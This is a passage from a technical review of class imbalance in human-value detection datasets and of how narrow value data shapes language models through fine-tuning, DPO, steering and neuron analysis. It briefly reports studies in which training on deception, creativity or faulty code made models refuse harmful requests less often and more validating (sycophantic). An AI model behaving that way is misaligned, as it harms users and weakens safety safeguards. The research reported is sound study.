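Accuracy has the opposite fault, because a classifier that never assigns Humility is right about that label 99.8% of the time. In *EAVIT*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT on the older ValueEval arguments and got an accuracy of 0.79 but an F1 of 0.41. Those arguments average about 3.4 of the 20 possible labels. If accuracy counts each yes-or-no decision, a classifier that never assigned any label would score about 0.83.

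Yeste and Rosso tuned a separate threshold for each value. Averaged over five training runs, their classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.293 and a micro-F1 of 0.343. They also gave the 19 definitions to Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose language model, and asked it to label the same sentences without training on the corpus. Its macro-F1 was 0.243.

The prompted model was given no training labels, so their imbalance couldn't have affected it. It had difficulty partly because it had no information about how readily the annotators marked a value. It assigned an average of 1.07 values per sentence, compared with the annotators' 0.58. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, so the score is a poor guide to what the best current models could do.

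### When rare classes merge

A network trained on sufficiently unbalanced labels can lose the ability to tell its rare classes apart, as Fang, He and colleagues describe in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021). If all classes are equally common, training makes their final-layer weights point as far apart as possible. If the ratio of examples per frequent class to examples per rare class exceeds a threshold, the rare classes' weights become identical, so the network gives them all the same score. Fang and colleagues call this minority collapse. They proved it for a simplified model that keeps only the last layer and treats the encoder's output as freely adjustable, and they observed it in image classifiers. They also found that oversampling the rare classes can prevent it.

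The gradient may explain this. The change to a value's weights is a sum over all the training sentences of each sentence's encoder output multiplied by p − y. At the start of training, the sums for Humility and Hedonism differ only in the terms for the roughly 490 sentences that express one of the two. The other 99% of the terms are the same, so they move both sets of weights in the same direction.

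However, the proof is for networks that choose exactly one class, whereas the ValueEval classifier decides on each value separately. We don't yet know whether its rare values merge. A researcher could check by measuring the angles between the 19 sets of weights.

### What coarse labels hide

Merging rare values into a broader label removes the shortage of examples, but the classifier can then fail on a rare value without anyone noticing. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues named this problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020). One of their examples is a classifier that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Most patients with a collapsed lung had already been treated with a chest drain, which is visible in the image. The classifier's overall chance of ranking a random positive image above a random negative one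 was 0.87. That chance was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one, who most need the diagnosis.

The same could easily happen with values. In the ValueEval test set, a merged Conformity label would have about 1,136 examples, 911 of them from Conformity: rules. A classifier that recognised only sentences about rules could find 80% of the merged label's examples and miss every sentence about humility or about not upsetting people.

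Oakden-Rayner and colleagues list four things that make a model likely to do badly on a hidden subgroup. One is that the subgroup is rare. The other three aren't about its size: poor labels, subtle distinguishing features, and a misleading feature that is correlated with the label.

A coarse label isn't necessarily easy to learn, either. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, merged stimulation, hedonism and both kinds of self-direction into one label, Openness to change. It covers 7.9% of test sentences, the same share as Security: societal. The best classifier for the pair of higher-order values that includes Openness had an F1 of 0.34 on that label, while the best published F1 for Security: societal is 0.45. The encoders differ, so the comparison is loose, but sentences about four different motives probably share less vocabulary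 than sentences about public safety.

### Does support predict performance?

In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) report the best F1 for each value across 34 set-ups, some with trained encoders and some with prompted language models. The training counts below come from the shares in their study of higher-order values.

| Value | Training sentences (approx.) | Test sentences | Best F1 | Best system |
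|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security: societal | 4,006 | 1,151 | 0.450 | Trained |
| Achievement | 2,873 | 911 | 0.395 | Trained |
| Conformity: rules | 2,730 | 911 | 0.447 | Trained |
| Power: resources | 2,238 | 805 | 0.423 | Trained |
| Universalism: concern | 2,224 | 735 | 0.432 | Trained |
| Power: dominance | 2,072 | 631 | 0.349 | Trained |
| Self-direction: action | 1,616 | 512 | 0.212 | Trained |
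| Stimulation | 1,173 | 371 | 0.294 | Trained |
| Benevolence: caring | 1,025 | 324 | 0.292 | Trained |
| Universalism: nature | 918 | 293 | 0.594 | Trained |
| Security: personal | 909 | 352 | 0.375 | Trained |
| Benevolence: dependability | 868 | 288 | 0.287 | Trained |
| Face | 810 | 267 | 0.257 | Trained |
| Conformity: interpersonal | 604 | 195 | 0.133 | Trained |
| Self-direction: thought | 577 | 171 | 0.156 | Prompted |
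| Tradition | 537 | 196 | 0.458 | Trained |
| Universalism: tolerance | 479 | 171 | 0.262 | Trained |
| Hedonism | 385 | 125 | 0.341 | Prompted |
| Humility | 107 | 30 | 0.179 | Prompted |

Support predicts F1, but not very well. The rank correlation is 0.58 with the test counts and 0.52 with the training counts, so support accounts for between a quarter and a third of the variation in rank. Part of that correlation comes from how F1 is calculated. The scores are also slightly inflated because they are the best of 34 attempts, which matters most for Humility, with only 30 test sentences.

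There are large exceptions to the link between number of examples and F1. Tradition and Conformity: interpersonal have almost the same number of examples, but Tradition's F1 is more than three times as high. Universalism: nature has the highest F1 of all, with fewer than a quarter as many training sentences as Security: societal. Self-direction: action has nearly twice as many training sentences as Universalism: nature but about a third of its F1.

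The last column is better evidence that rarity does some harm. Trained encoders did best on 16 of the 19 values. Prompted models did best on the other three, which are among the five values with the fewest training sentences. The prompted models had no training labels, so a shortage of labels couldn't affect them. Their lead on these three values is stronger evidence because they were much worse overall. Even so, they also did badly on Humility, so more training examples alone might not make it easy to classify.

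### The rarest class that scored best

The classifier in the Value Imprint audit is a sharper counterexample. Obi and colleagues tested it on the hand-labelled items they had held back from training and report these scores:

| Category | Hand-labelled items | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 2,403 | 0.831 |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 1,999 | 0.815 |
| Duty and accountability | 619 | 0.813 |
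| Civility and tolerance | 495 | 0.808 |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 396 | 0.629 |
| Well-being and peace | 386 | 0.649 |
| Justice and rights | 203 | 0.883 |

Obi and colleagues attribute the low scores for empathy and well-being to underrepresentation and recommend more data. But justice has about half as many examples as either and scored highest of all. The rank correlation between support and F1 is 0.21 across all seven categories and 0.94 when justice is excluded. Seven categories are too few to establish a rule either way. The test set has only about 41 justice items, so its F1 of 0.883 could be off by about 10 points, but it would still be well above the score for empathy.

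A likely reason is distinct wording. The published examples for justice are about buying a slave and hitting a dog, subjects that hardly ever come up under the other categories. In the example for empathy, someone with anxiety asks for help feeling comfortable around people, which could just as well be labeled as well-being, which includes mental health, or as finding practical information. The example for well-being, on how to lose ten pounds quickly, is also a request for practical information. Every item has exactly one label, so when an item fits two values, a classifier that predicts the unlabeled one is marked wrong.

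Distinct wording would also explain much of the ValueEval table. Sentences about nature tend to mention forests, emissions or the climate, and sentences about tradition tend to mention religion or holidays. Avoiding offence and valuing independent thought have no such standard words. In their study of higher-order values, Yeste and Rosso similarly suggest that classifiers detect the language of rules and order more reliably than that of novelty and autonomy.

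But a high score on a few distinctive examples can be misleading. Obi and colleagues say that so little data can't capture the full variety of justice, however accurate the classifier is. A model that recognises slavery and cruelty to dogs may not recognise a tenant's complaint about an unfair eviction.

Annotators' mistakes also limit a classifier's scores, especially on rare values. Suppose annotators find 80% of the true cases of each value and wrongly mark 0.1% of other sentences. A perfect classifier would then have an F1 of about 0.88 on Security: societal but 0.68 on Humility, because a larger share of the Humility labels would be false. Calculating the real limits would require annotators' error rates for each value.

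Sometimes the evidence for a value is outside the sentence being classified. In their study of context, Yeste and Rosso gave the trained classifier the surrounding document as well as the sentence, and macro-F1 rose from 0.260 to 0.285. With the same labels, Hedonism gained 0.100, Face 0.089 and Tradition 0.086, while Humility gained only 0.019.

### Weights and resampling

The simplest remedy is to make each rare example count for more. A common formula, available in the software library scikit-learn, gives class c the weight

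w_c = N / (K × n_c)

where N is the number of examples, K the number of classes and n_c the number of examples in the class. For the Value Imprint data, information seeking gets 6,501 / (7 × 2,403) = 0.39 and justice gets 6,501 / (7 × 203) = 4.57. One justice item counts as much as 11.8 information-seeking items, and all seven classes have the same total weight.

Obi and colleagues used class weights like these and also sampled rare classes more often. If the sampler also balanced the classes, the two corrections multiplied, giving justice 11.8 times the total weight of information seeking. That should make a classifier overpredict justice, but theirs predicted it less often in the full dataset than the hand labels would suggest, so the sampler may not have fully balanced the classes. They didn't publish results without the corrections, so it's unclear how much either one contributed to the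 score for justice. Empathy and well-being also got above-average weights and still scored badly.

For separate yes-or-no decisions, a developer can multiply the gradient of each positive example by w. For Humility, positive and negative examples get equal total weight when w is 417. In the simplest case, this multiplies the predicted odds by 417, which is equivalent to lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.0024. But if the best F1 is around 0.18, the best threshold for F1 is about 0.09, equivalent to a w of about 10. A w of 417 is therefore about 40 times too high for F1, though it makes sense for a developer who would accept hundreds of false alarms to avoid missing one case.

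Resampling has a similar effect to weighting but spreads it over more batches. If Humility sentences appear ten times as often, one turns up about every 3 batches instead of every 26. They are still the same 107 sentences, so the classifier may memorise them. Removing sentences without Humility is worse, since a balanced set would contain only 214 sentences and give the classifier almost nothing from which to learn the other 18 values.

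Zhu and colleagues had a language model write about 8,000 new arguments, some aimed at the rarest values. They also trained their classifier on explanations of the labels and on the definitions of the values. Its F1 on the ValueEval arguments was 0.57, compared with 0.45 for ordinary fine-tuning of the same model, but that gain reflects all of these changes together.

### Changing the loss or the threshold

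Asymmetric loss, which Ridnik and colleagues proposed in 2021, reduces the influence of easy negative examples. For a sentence without the value, it replaces the usual loss with

L = −q^γ ln(1 − q), where q = max(p − m, 0)

With a margin m of 0.05, a negative sentence (one not labeled with the value) has no effect on training if its predicted probability is below 5%. The exponent γ shrinks the effect of other sentences the classifier already gets nearly right. This looks well suited to Humility, where almost every sentence is an easy negative.

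In *Beyond Independent Labels*, it didn't help:

| Method | Macro-F1 | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy | 0.293 | 0.343 |
| Asymmetric loss | 0.283 | 0.331 |
| Penalty for distance on the circle | 0.296 | 0.342 |
| Smoothed targets | 0.165 | 0.166 |
| Cross-entropy with circular decoder | 0.294 | 0.343 |

Asymmetric loss did no better than plain cross-entropy, but the difference between the first two rows isn't statistically significant over five runs, so it doesn't show that asymmetric loss was worse. Asymmetric loss was less reliable, with a standard deviation in macro-F1 of 0.019 between runs, about five times that of plain cross-entropy. It may not have helped because it mainly raises the probabilities of rare values, and the separate thresholds had already compensated for low probabilities.

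Logit adjustment corrects for frequency directly. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues set it out in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (2020). The classifier picks the class with the highest value of

z_c − τ ln π_c

where π_c is the share of training examples in class c and τ sets the strength of the correction. At τ = 1, justice in the Value Imprint data gains 2.47 on information seeking, which is the logarithm of 11.8, the ratio of their class weights. A developer can apply the correction after training or build it into the loss. It aims for the best average recall across classes, which isn't the same as the best F1. Where the classifier decides on each value separately, as with ValueEval, applying it after training amounts to one particular choice of thresholds.

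Tuning the thresholds on labelled data is usually more practical, and it seems to have helped most consistently. In their study of higher-order values, Yeste and Rosso found that tuned thresholds significantly beat 0.5 in every group of values they tested. Comparing two of their other papers also suggests a benefit. With nearly the same encoder and training, a single threshold of 0.18 for all values gave a macro-F1 of 0.260, and separate thresholds gave 0.293. But an older encoder got 0.281 with a threshold of 0.5, so thresholds can't fully explain the differences in score.

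The abstract of the higher-order study overstates the gain from tuning. It says that tuning raised macro-F1 from 0.41 to 0.57 for one pair of merged labels, Social focus and Personal focus, but the classifiers that reached 0.57 also had additional features, such as word lists for emotions. Tuning raised the plain classifier's score only to 0.43. For Openness and Conservation, tuning lowered macro-F1 from 0.42 to 0.38, probably because the thresholds fitted quirks of the validation data. Such overfitting is a greater danger for Humility, which has only about 43 validation sentences.

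Thresholds tuned for F1 also led to overcounting, as they did in Yeste and Rosso's study of classifiers as measuring instruments. In *Beyond Independent Labels*, the tuned classifier assigned about 11,700 labels to the test sentences, 39% more than the annotators did.

### Hierarchies and the circle

Schwartz's theory groups related values into broader categories, which offers another way to help classifiers detect rare values. A classifier might recognise the category a sentence belongs to even when it can't identify the exact value. The higher-order study tested this with a gate, in which one classifier decides which merged categories are present and a second can assign a value only if the first found its category.

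A gate like this can remove the second classifier's false labels, but it can't add true labels that the classifier missed. If the classifier finds half of the cases of a value and the gate lets through 70% of those, recall falls from 50% to 35%. In the experiments, gated classifiers had a lower macro-F1 than ungated ones in seven of eight groups of values, and the difference was significant in four. For example, macro-F1 for the personally focused values was 0.287 with the gate and 0.305 without it.

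A different gate, which first removed sentences that expressed no value, did not improve macro-F1 on the full test set. It had raised macro-F1 by 0.14 to 0.20 in validation, but only because that evaluation left out the sentences the gate had removed.

Averaging several classifiers worked better than gating. It raised macro-F1 from 0.286 to 0.303 for one broad group of values and from 0.321 to 0.342 for another. Both gains were significant. All these results come from single training runs, so small differences may not replicate.

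*Beyond Independent Labels* uses the circle of values instead of a hierarchy. One method penalizes the model for putting probability on values far from the correct one on the circle. The penalty made no significant difference, and a randomly shuffled circle worked about as well as the real one.

The smoothed targets in the table above are a more drastic change. If a sentence expresses value i, every other value j gets a target of

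exp(−d(i, j)² / τ)

instead of 0, where d is the distance around the circle. Yeste and Rosso describe this as a small amount of supervision for nearby values, but it isn't small. Even at the narrowest setting they tried, τ = 0.1, an immediate neighbour gets a target of 0.90. A sentence about a family festival, labelled Tradition, would count as almost a full example of Security: societal.

The effect is worse for rare values. Humility's immediate neighbours on the circle, Conformity: interpersonal and Benevolence: dependability, have about 1,470 training sentences between them. Each sentence counts as 0.90 of a Humility example, so together they add the equivalent of about 1,300 examples to the 107 real ones. The classifier would mostly learn to equate Humility with its neighbours, so the collapse in macro-F1 to 0.165 isn't surprising.

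The circular decoder adjusts the classifier's predicted labels without changing its training. For each sentence, it looks for the set of values with the highest total score. The score is the sum of each value's logit minus its threshold, plus a bonus for pairs of neighbours on the circle and minus a penalty for pairs of opposites. In one example, the classifier had correctly labelled a sentence about raising women's retirement age with Power: dominance, but had also added two values from the far side of the circle, which the decoder removed.

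The bonus is at most 0.1 on the logit scale, which raises the odds by about 10%. That makes little difference to a value whose odds start at 1 to 417. The decoder changed the labels of only 2.5% of the test sentences. F1 stayed the same partly because Yeste and Rosso only considered settings that preserved it in validation. The labels became more consistent with the circle, but not when the circle was shuffled or based on which values occur together in the data.

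The largest improvement in these studies came from giving the classifier more text. In the study of context, Yeste and Rosso added the surrounding document and two short passages about the values, such as a definition or advice on telling two values apart, which raised macro-F1 from 0.260 to 0.314. Passages chosen at random worked almost as well as relevant ones (0.311), so the classifier seems to benefit from descriptions of the values in general. Humility was an exception, as its F1 fell by 0.005 when the passages were added to the document.

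## How narrow value data affects a language model

A value classifier learns directly from labels, but a chatbot learns mostly from unlabeled texts. Narrow value data can still change what a chatbot's training rewards, which depends mainly on the values in the texts. Narrow labels also limit what researchers can find inside a model and which side effects of training they notice.

### Why a shared value gives no signal

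After pretraining on a huge collection of text, a model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to reproduce example answers. It then goes through preference optimization, in which it learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way to use such pairs. It compares the model with a frozen copy from the start of this stage. For each answer, let g be the natural logarithm of the model's probability for the answer divided by the copy's probability for it. The loss for a pair is

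L = −ln σ(β(g_preferred − g_rejected))

A higher β keeps the model closer to the copy, and 0.1 is a common setting. At the start of training, the model and the copy are identical, so both g values are 0 and the loss is 0.693.

Suppose a small change to the model doubles the probability of every answer that advises going home for the family festival, and leaves the probabilities of answers that advise taking the trip alone. With β at 0.1, the loss changes like this:

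| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go home (clearly written) | Go home (rambling) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Go home | Take the trip | 0.693 | 0.659 |
| Take the trip | Go home | 0.693 | 0.728 |

If a model shifts toward tradition and both answers in a pair advise going home, both probabilities rise equally and the loss stays the same. Training on such pairs therefore doesn't push the model toward or away from tradition, even if every answer in the dataset favours it. The shift does affect the loss when the two answers disagree about tradition, but a dataset with equal numbers of pairs preferring each side gives no overall push.

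More generally, suppose that a share q of the pairs that differ in some value favour the answer that expresses it, and that these pairs differ in nothing else. The loss is then lowest when

β(g_with − g_without) = ln(q / (1 − q))

In the pooled preference data of Arora and colleagues, q is 50.6% for fairness and 36% for violence. With β at 0.1, complete training would multiply the odds of a fair answer by only 1.3 and divide the odds of a violent answer by about 300. These figures only illustrate the contrast, because real pairs differ in many ways and real training stops well short of completion.

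Supervised fine-tuning has no rejected answers. Its loss for an example is −ln of the answer's probability, so the same change to the model would double the probability of every answer that advises going home and lower the loss on each by 0.693. Every example therefore reinforces a value that all the answers share.

### The value gap in preference data

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measures how each stage of training changes a model's values. It defines a value as a model's stance on a topic, such as immigration or abortion. This differs from a Schwartz value, since someone might oppose immigration out of concern for security or for tradition. The researchers asked models 550 questions on 11 topics, five times each, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

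Supervised fine-tuning quickly changed the models' answers. When the researchers trained Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. When they trained it on Alpaca, a set of AI-written instructions and answers, its share of supportive answers rose by 15 points instead.

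These changes match the contents of the two datasets. About 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral, often because the chatbot had declined to answer, and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. Neither dataset has value labels, so a model can pick up values that nobody has labelled.

Preference optimization on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values, so they compared the stances of the two answers in the pairs closest in subject to their own questions. In most pairs the stances were very close, and the answers differed mainly in length, tone and style.

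In their audit of HH-RLHF, Obi and colleagues found almost identical totals for preferred and rejected answers, but large differences between pairs could cancel out in those totals. Bhatia and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the answers pair by pair. Arora and colleagues did find many pairs in which only one answer expresses a value such as empathy. The findings probably differ because answers to the same question often vary in warmth or creativity but rarely take opposite sides on abortion.

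To test whether a wider gap would change the models more, Bhatia and colleagues had a language model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They then trained models to prefer one side, using three methods. PPO trains a separate reward model and penalizes the language model for moving far from its starting point. SimPO resembles DPO but has no frozen copy, and its push fades once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin. The table shows the change in supportive answers, in percentage points, for Llama 3 3B after fine-tuning on WildChat. (The UltraFeedback figures appear to be for the same model.)

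| Topic | UltraFeedback: PPO | DPO | SimPO | Synthetic pairs: PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 5 | 7 | 11 | −1 | 84 | 43 |
| Immigration | 11 | 2 | 18 | 0 | 53 | 15 |
| Climate action | 20 | 1 | 27 | 5 | 44 | 24 |

The DPO results fit the explanation well. With the preferred and rejected answers swapped, DPO raised the model's opposition to abortion by 90 points, so the direction of the preference matters.

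The other two methods fit less well. PPO changed the model more on UltraFeedback than on the synthetic pairs, and SimPO did so on two of the three topics. Changes of 20 or 27 points on climate action are not small, although Bhatia and colleagues call the changes on UltraFeedback minimal. UltraFeedback also has over six times as many pairs, which gives a model more time to change.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the differences between methods to the formulas they use, but their DPO runs also used a learning rate 20 times as high as the others. The synthetic data differs from UltraFeedback in its prompts as well as its value gap. All of its prompts were chosen for their closeness to one of the 11 topics, so the signal is more concentrated.

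On racism, the model shifted away from the stance it was rewarded for. Rewarding answers that support racism lowered the model's support for it by 7 points, and rewarding answers that oppose it raised support by 18 points. The stance labels for this topic may be unreliable.

### Refusals can change many values at once

Preference optimization can change values more than Bhatia and colleagues found. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a post from the MATS research programme, follows the open model Olmo 3 7B through each stage of training. The evaluation ranks 265 values using 43,960 questions, each an implicit choice between two of them. The ranking changed a lot during supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), but very little during the final stage of reinforcement learning. Values related to safety, such as trauma responsiveness, rose during fine-tuning and then fell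 during DPO.

This may be partly because the model's scores on many of these values depend on whether it refuses. In this evaluation, an answer that strongly favours intellectual property rights is usually a refusal. So if DPO makes a model more willing to comply with requests, it will also lower the model's scores on intellectual property rights and many other values, even if no pair in the training data concerns them. When the MATS researchers made a version of the evaluation without refusals, the changes in values still correlated with how closely each value was linked to refusal, but less strongly.

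The researchers also found that narrow training data can affect values that seem unrelated to it. Training a model on faulty computer code lowered some safety-related values. They tried to predict such changes from the text of the training data alone, but this didn't work for the code. A method based on the model's internal activations did moderately well. The effect of narrow data therefore seems to depend partly on what the model already associates with it.

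### Training a model towards one value

Arora and colleagues created a value gap on purpose. For each of their 15 values, they took the pairs in which exactly one answer expressed the value and marked that answer as preferred, reversing the original preference where necessary. They trained eight models from the Llama, OLMo and Mistral families on each set. They also instructed the models to express the value, with and without the training.

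To measure the result, they had each model respond to 6,360 writing prompts on 212 political issues and used another model to identify the values in the responses. The table gives the percentage of responses that expressed the target value, averaged over the 15 values. Each range covers the models in that row.

| Models | Neither | Instruction only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three base models | 1.4–1.9 | 1.2–1.9 | 5.4–10.5 | 18.7–27.4 |
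| Two models after supervised fine-tuning | 2.8–3.0 | 25.5–33.8 | 4.1 | 30.9–38.2 |
| Three fully trained chat models | 2.7–2.8 | 16.2–53.8 | 3.9–4.5 | 21.5–56.4 |

Training alone had little effect on the chat models, and far less than an instruction did, even though every pair rewarded the target value. The effect of training may have been small partly because Arora and colleagues trained only a small number of added weights.

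Lowering β had a large effect in the combined setting. Models trained towards fairness expressed it in 82% of responses with β at 0.01, compared with 39% at 0.9. The DPO formula implies this result, since a lower β lets the model move further from the frozen copy. Bhatia and colleagues report the opposite effect for their own models and don't explain the conflict with the formula.

The number of training pairs for a value only moderately predicted how often that value appeared in responses, with a rank correlation of 0.53 at β = 0.1. Justice had 3,590 pairs and appeared in 50% of responses, while engagement had 8,899 pairs and appeared in 2%. The test prompts favour justice, because an essay about fascism or environmental policy has more to do with justice than with keeping a conversation going.

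Models trained towards one value often expressed related ones too, such as innovation in models trained for creativity and fairness in those trained for justice. Some values were hard to train into the chat models and fine-tuned models. When Arora and colleagues trained them towards deception, the most common values in their responses were transparency, accountability, understanding, respect and justice. The published rankings don't subtract how common each value was before training, so some of the additional values probably reflect the models' normal behaviour.

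The effect on safety depended on which value the models were trained towards. When Arora and colleagues gave them harmful requests, models trained towards empathy, honesty, legality or privacy refused more often. Training towards violence or deception made refusals less common, and training towards creativity reduced them even more. A developer who assumed creativity was unrelated to safety would have no reason to test for this effect.

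Training on each of the 15 values made the models more empathetic and more validating, meaning they affirmed the user's opinions and feelings more often. Arora and colleagues call this sycophancy, but they measured validating language, not whether the models agreed with false statements. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

These safety and validation results come from models that had both the training and the instruction. Since the instruction affected the chat models' values much more than the training did, it may also account for much of the change in their behaviour. These models were compared with the original models, so the results can't separate the effect of a particular value from the effect of extra training on preference pairs in general.

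### Finding values inside a model

Hu and colleagues wanted to find neurons that respond to particular values, and they needed many labelled examples of each value to do it. They had GPT-4o-mini write a dataset called C-Voice, in Chinese and English, about 12 Chinese social values:

| Level | Values |
|---|---|
| Nation | Prosperity, democracy, justice, rule of law |
| Society | Civility, harmony, freedom, equality |
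| Person | Patriotism, dedication, integrity, friendliness |

Each example is a first-person story about a dilemma, with one option that upholds the value and one that violates it. For each value, 6,000 examples activate neurons and include an explanation of why the first option is better. Another 200 have no explanation and test the model's choices. The labels are perfectly balanced, but the 6,000 examples are less varied than a set that large might seem, because the stories for each value cover only two types of conflict. For dedication, one type sets personal interests against social responsibilities.

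Hu and colleagues fed the examples to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They counted a neuron as active on a token if its output was above zero. For each neuron and each value v, they calculated

p_v = (tokens in the value's texts on which the neuron is active) / (all tokens in those texts)

They then divided each p_v by the sum of all 12, which gives shares p̂_v that add up to 1, and calculated the entropy:

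VAPE = −Σ p̂_v ln p̂_v

This is the same formula as for the diversity of labels, but here the search is for low scores. A neuron equally active for all 12 values scores ln 12, or 2.48. A neuron active on 12% of tokens for equality and 1% for each of the other values scores 1.84. Hu and colleagues kept the neurons with the lowest entropy, 1.5% of them for English and 2% for Chinese, and linked each to the values for which it was often active.

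The method can link a neuron only to values on the list. Suppose a neuron responds as strongly to humility, which has no label in C-Voice, as it does to equality. The method would link the neuron only to equality, but would link it to both values if humility had a label. A list limited to fairness, privacy and harm would make such mistakes more likely because it has fewer values to compare.

Unequal numbers of examples would affect the formula less, because p_v is a proportion. Thirty examples of 300 tokens each would give 9,000 tokens, enough to measure a 1% activation rate fairly precisely if the tokens were independent. But the tokens aren't independent, and thirty stories might all concern the same few situations, so a shortage of examples would be harmful mainly because the examples would lack variety.

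To check that the neurons matter, Hu and colleagues switched them off and measured again how strongly the model supported each option. Support for the matching value usually fell more than support for most other values. The test is fairly lenient, because a value counts as a success if its drop is among the four largest of 12, which would happen by chance for a third of the values. Some neurons were also linked to more than one value. The sets for justice and rule of law overlapped heavily, and switching off either affected both values.

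They tested existing datasets by replacing C-Voice's equality examples with 6,000 from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, and its rule-of-law examples with 4,000 from two safety benchmarks, VLSBench and SafetyBench. They kept the C-Voice examples for the other ten values. When they switched off the neurons found with the new data, the model's support for equality and rule of law fell much less than it had with the neurons found using only C-Voice. They concluded that C-Voice is the better dataset.

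C-Voice is probably better for this purpose, but the test doesn't show that unbalanced labels were the problem. Equality still had 6,000 examples and rule of law had 4,000, so the largest imbalance ratio was only 1.5. The source and format changed much more, since BBQ consists of short questions about social groups, while C-Voice has stories with explanations. The stories used to measure the final effect also came from C-Voice, which gave its examples an advantage. The test covered only Mistral, in Chinese.

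Hu and colleagues also varied the amount of data for all values together. Performance first fell and then rose as the dataset grew, with larger swings in Chinese. This suggests that more data eventually helps, but the relationship is too irregular to show how many examples a rare value needs.

### Side effects on values without a label

Researchers can also change a model's values while it runs, without further training. This method, called steering, often changes other values as well as the intended one. In *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) call an unintended increase in another value "value leakage". When they used an older steering method, ConVA, to make Llama 3 8B favour achievement, the model also favoured power and stimulation more.

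They measured this with 100 questions for each of Schwartz's ten original values. Let S_j be the share of answers that favour value j. The leakage from steering towards value i is

leakage(i→j) = max(S_j after steering towards i − S_j before, 0)

They divided this by the increase in S_j when they steered towards j itself. A result of 1 means that steering towards achievement, say, raised power as much as steering towards power did. The average was 0.673 for ConVA.

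Yang and colleagues propose NeVA, a method that changes only a small share of a model's neurons, typically 3% of those in the layers it edits. It trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activations to find the direction that corresponds to a value. It then picks the neurons whose output points most strongly along or against that direction and adjusts their activity. When the researchers edited randomly chosen neurons instead, the model behaved much like the original.

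NeVA had an average leakage of 0.402, about 40% lower than ConVA's, and most of the remaining leakage was between related values. Some of the improvement may come from the leakage ratio itself, which falls when steering directly towards a value has a larger effect. For achievement, ConVA raised the share of favourable answers from 6% to 28%, while NeVA raised it to 52%. If steering towards power also raised achievement by 10 points under both methods, the ratio would be 0.45 for ConVA and 0.22 for NeVA. The measure also ignores decreases, so a method that suppressed tradition whenever it promoted stimulation would not score worse for doing so.

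Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, asked whether values change together from one situation to the next. They created 29,568 examples, each combining a scenario, a value and an action, and had models rate the actions before and after an intervention. They tested four models, mostly by giving them a few examples of the desired judgements. For every pair of Schwartz's ten values, they calculated the correlation between the changes in the two values across situations. The overall tax is

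nVAT = √(sum of the squared correlations) / √10

The measure counts any linked change toward the tax, even a welcome one. Schwartz's theory predicts some of these changes because neighbouring values are compatible, so a tax of zero would be an odd goal.

Chen and Shen say that interventions with similar gains on the target value can have very different taxes. Their figures support this only weakly, since the tax ranges from 0.09 to 0.15 across all the prompting experiments, with standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.02. The formula would give at least 1 if it included each value's correlation with itself, so the published figures presumably exclude these self-correlations. If so, they imply a typical correlation of only 0.03 to 0.05 between two values.

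The tax also had little to do with how well the intervention worked. One intervention on GPT-4o-mini had a tax of 0.14 and a gain of 0.02, while one on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a tax of 0.13 and a gain of 0.83. In Chen and Shen's table, the best gain on Qwen3 4B was 0.125 for DPO and 0.029 for supervised fine-tuning, although they write that fine-tuning achieved higher gains.

Yang and colleagues therefore provide the stronger evidence that steering one value changes others. Their result also shows that a short label list can hide these changes. BeaverTails has no category for achievement, power or stimulation, so a developer who checked the steered model only against its categories could easily see no change. Chen and Shen found that conformity, tradition and security were most often linked to changes in other values, and BeaverTails has no category for tradition either.

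Even 15 values can be too few. For each of 15 target values, Arora and colleagues list the five most common values in responses from their chat and fine-tuned models. Of these 75 entries, 48 are values outside the 15, such as understanding, inclusivity and transparency. The researchers found them only because they let a model name values freely.

### What models already know

The main argument against worrying about narrow labels is that a language model learns most of what it knows about values from pretraining. The pretraining text includes novels, sermons, family advice and political speeches, none of which needed labels. Models' outputs also reflect far more values than any label list contains. Huang and colleagues found 3,307 in conversations with Claude, although some surely came from later training.

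The experiments on individual values support this argument. Arora and colleagues got one chat model to express a target value in 54% of its responses just by asking it to. Base models hardly responded to the same instructions. They are poor at following any instructions, though, so this doesn't show that they lack the values.

Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal representations. They used only about 70 pairs of examples for each probe and kept the probes with an accuracy above 95%. A probe can't learn a value like tradition from so few pairs unless the model already represents something close to it. The researchers chose the best probes from many layers and tested them on carefully matched pairs, so the accuracy would be lower on ordinary text.

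This can be true even though value classifiers score poorly on rare values. Even a good detector gets a low F1 on a value as rare as humility, because its false alarms outnumber the true cases, so a classifier with a low score can still recognise the value fairly well.

However, a model that can express a value on request may not do so by default. Without an instruction or extra training, the models that Arora and colleagues tested expressed a given target value in no more than 3% of responses on average. Most users never tell a chatbot which values to consider, so someone who asks whether to skip the family festival gets the kind of answer that the model's training has made likely. Bhatia and colleagues showed that training on example answers can change this kind of default quickly. If those examples rarely mention tradition, the model may rarely mention it too, even though it could explain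 the case for tradition well if asked.

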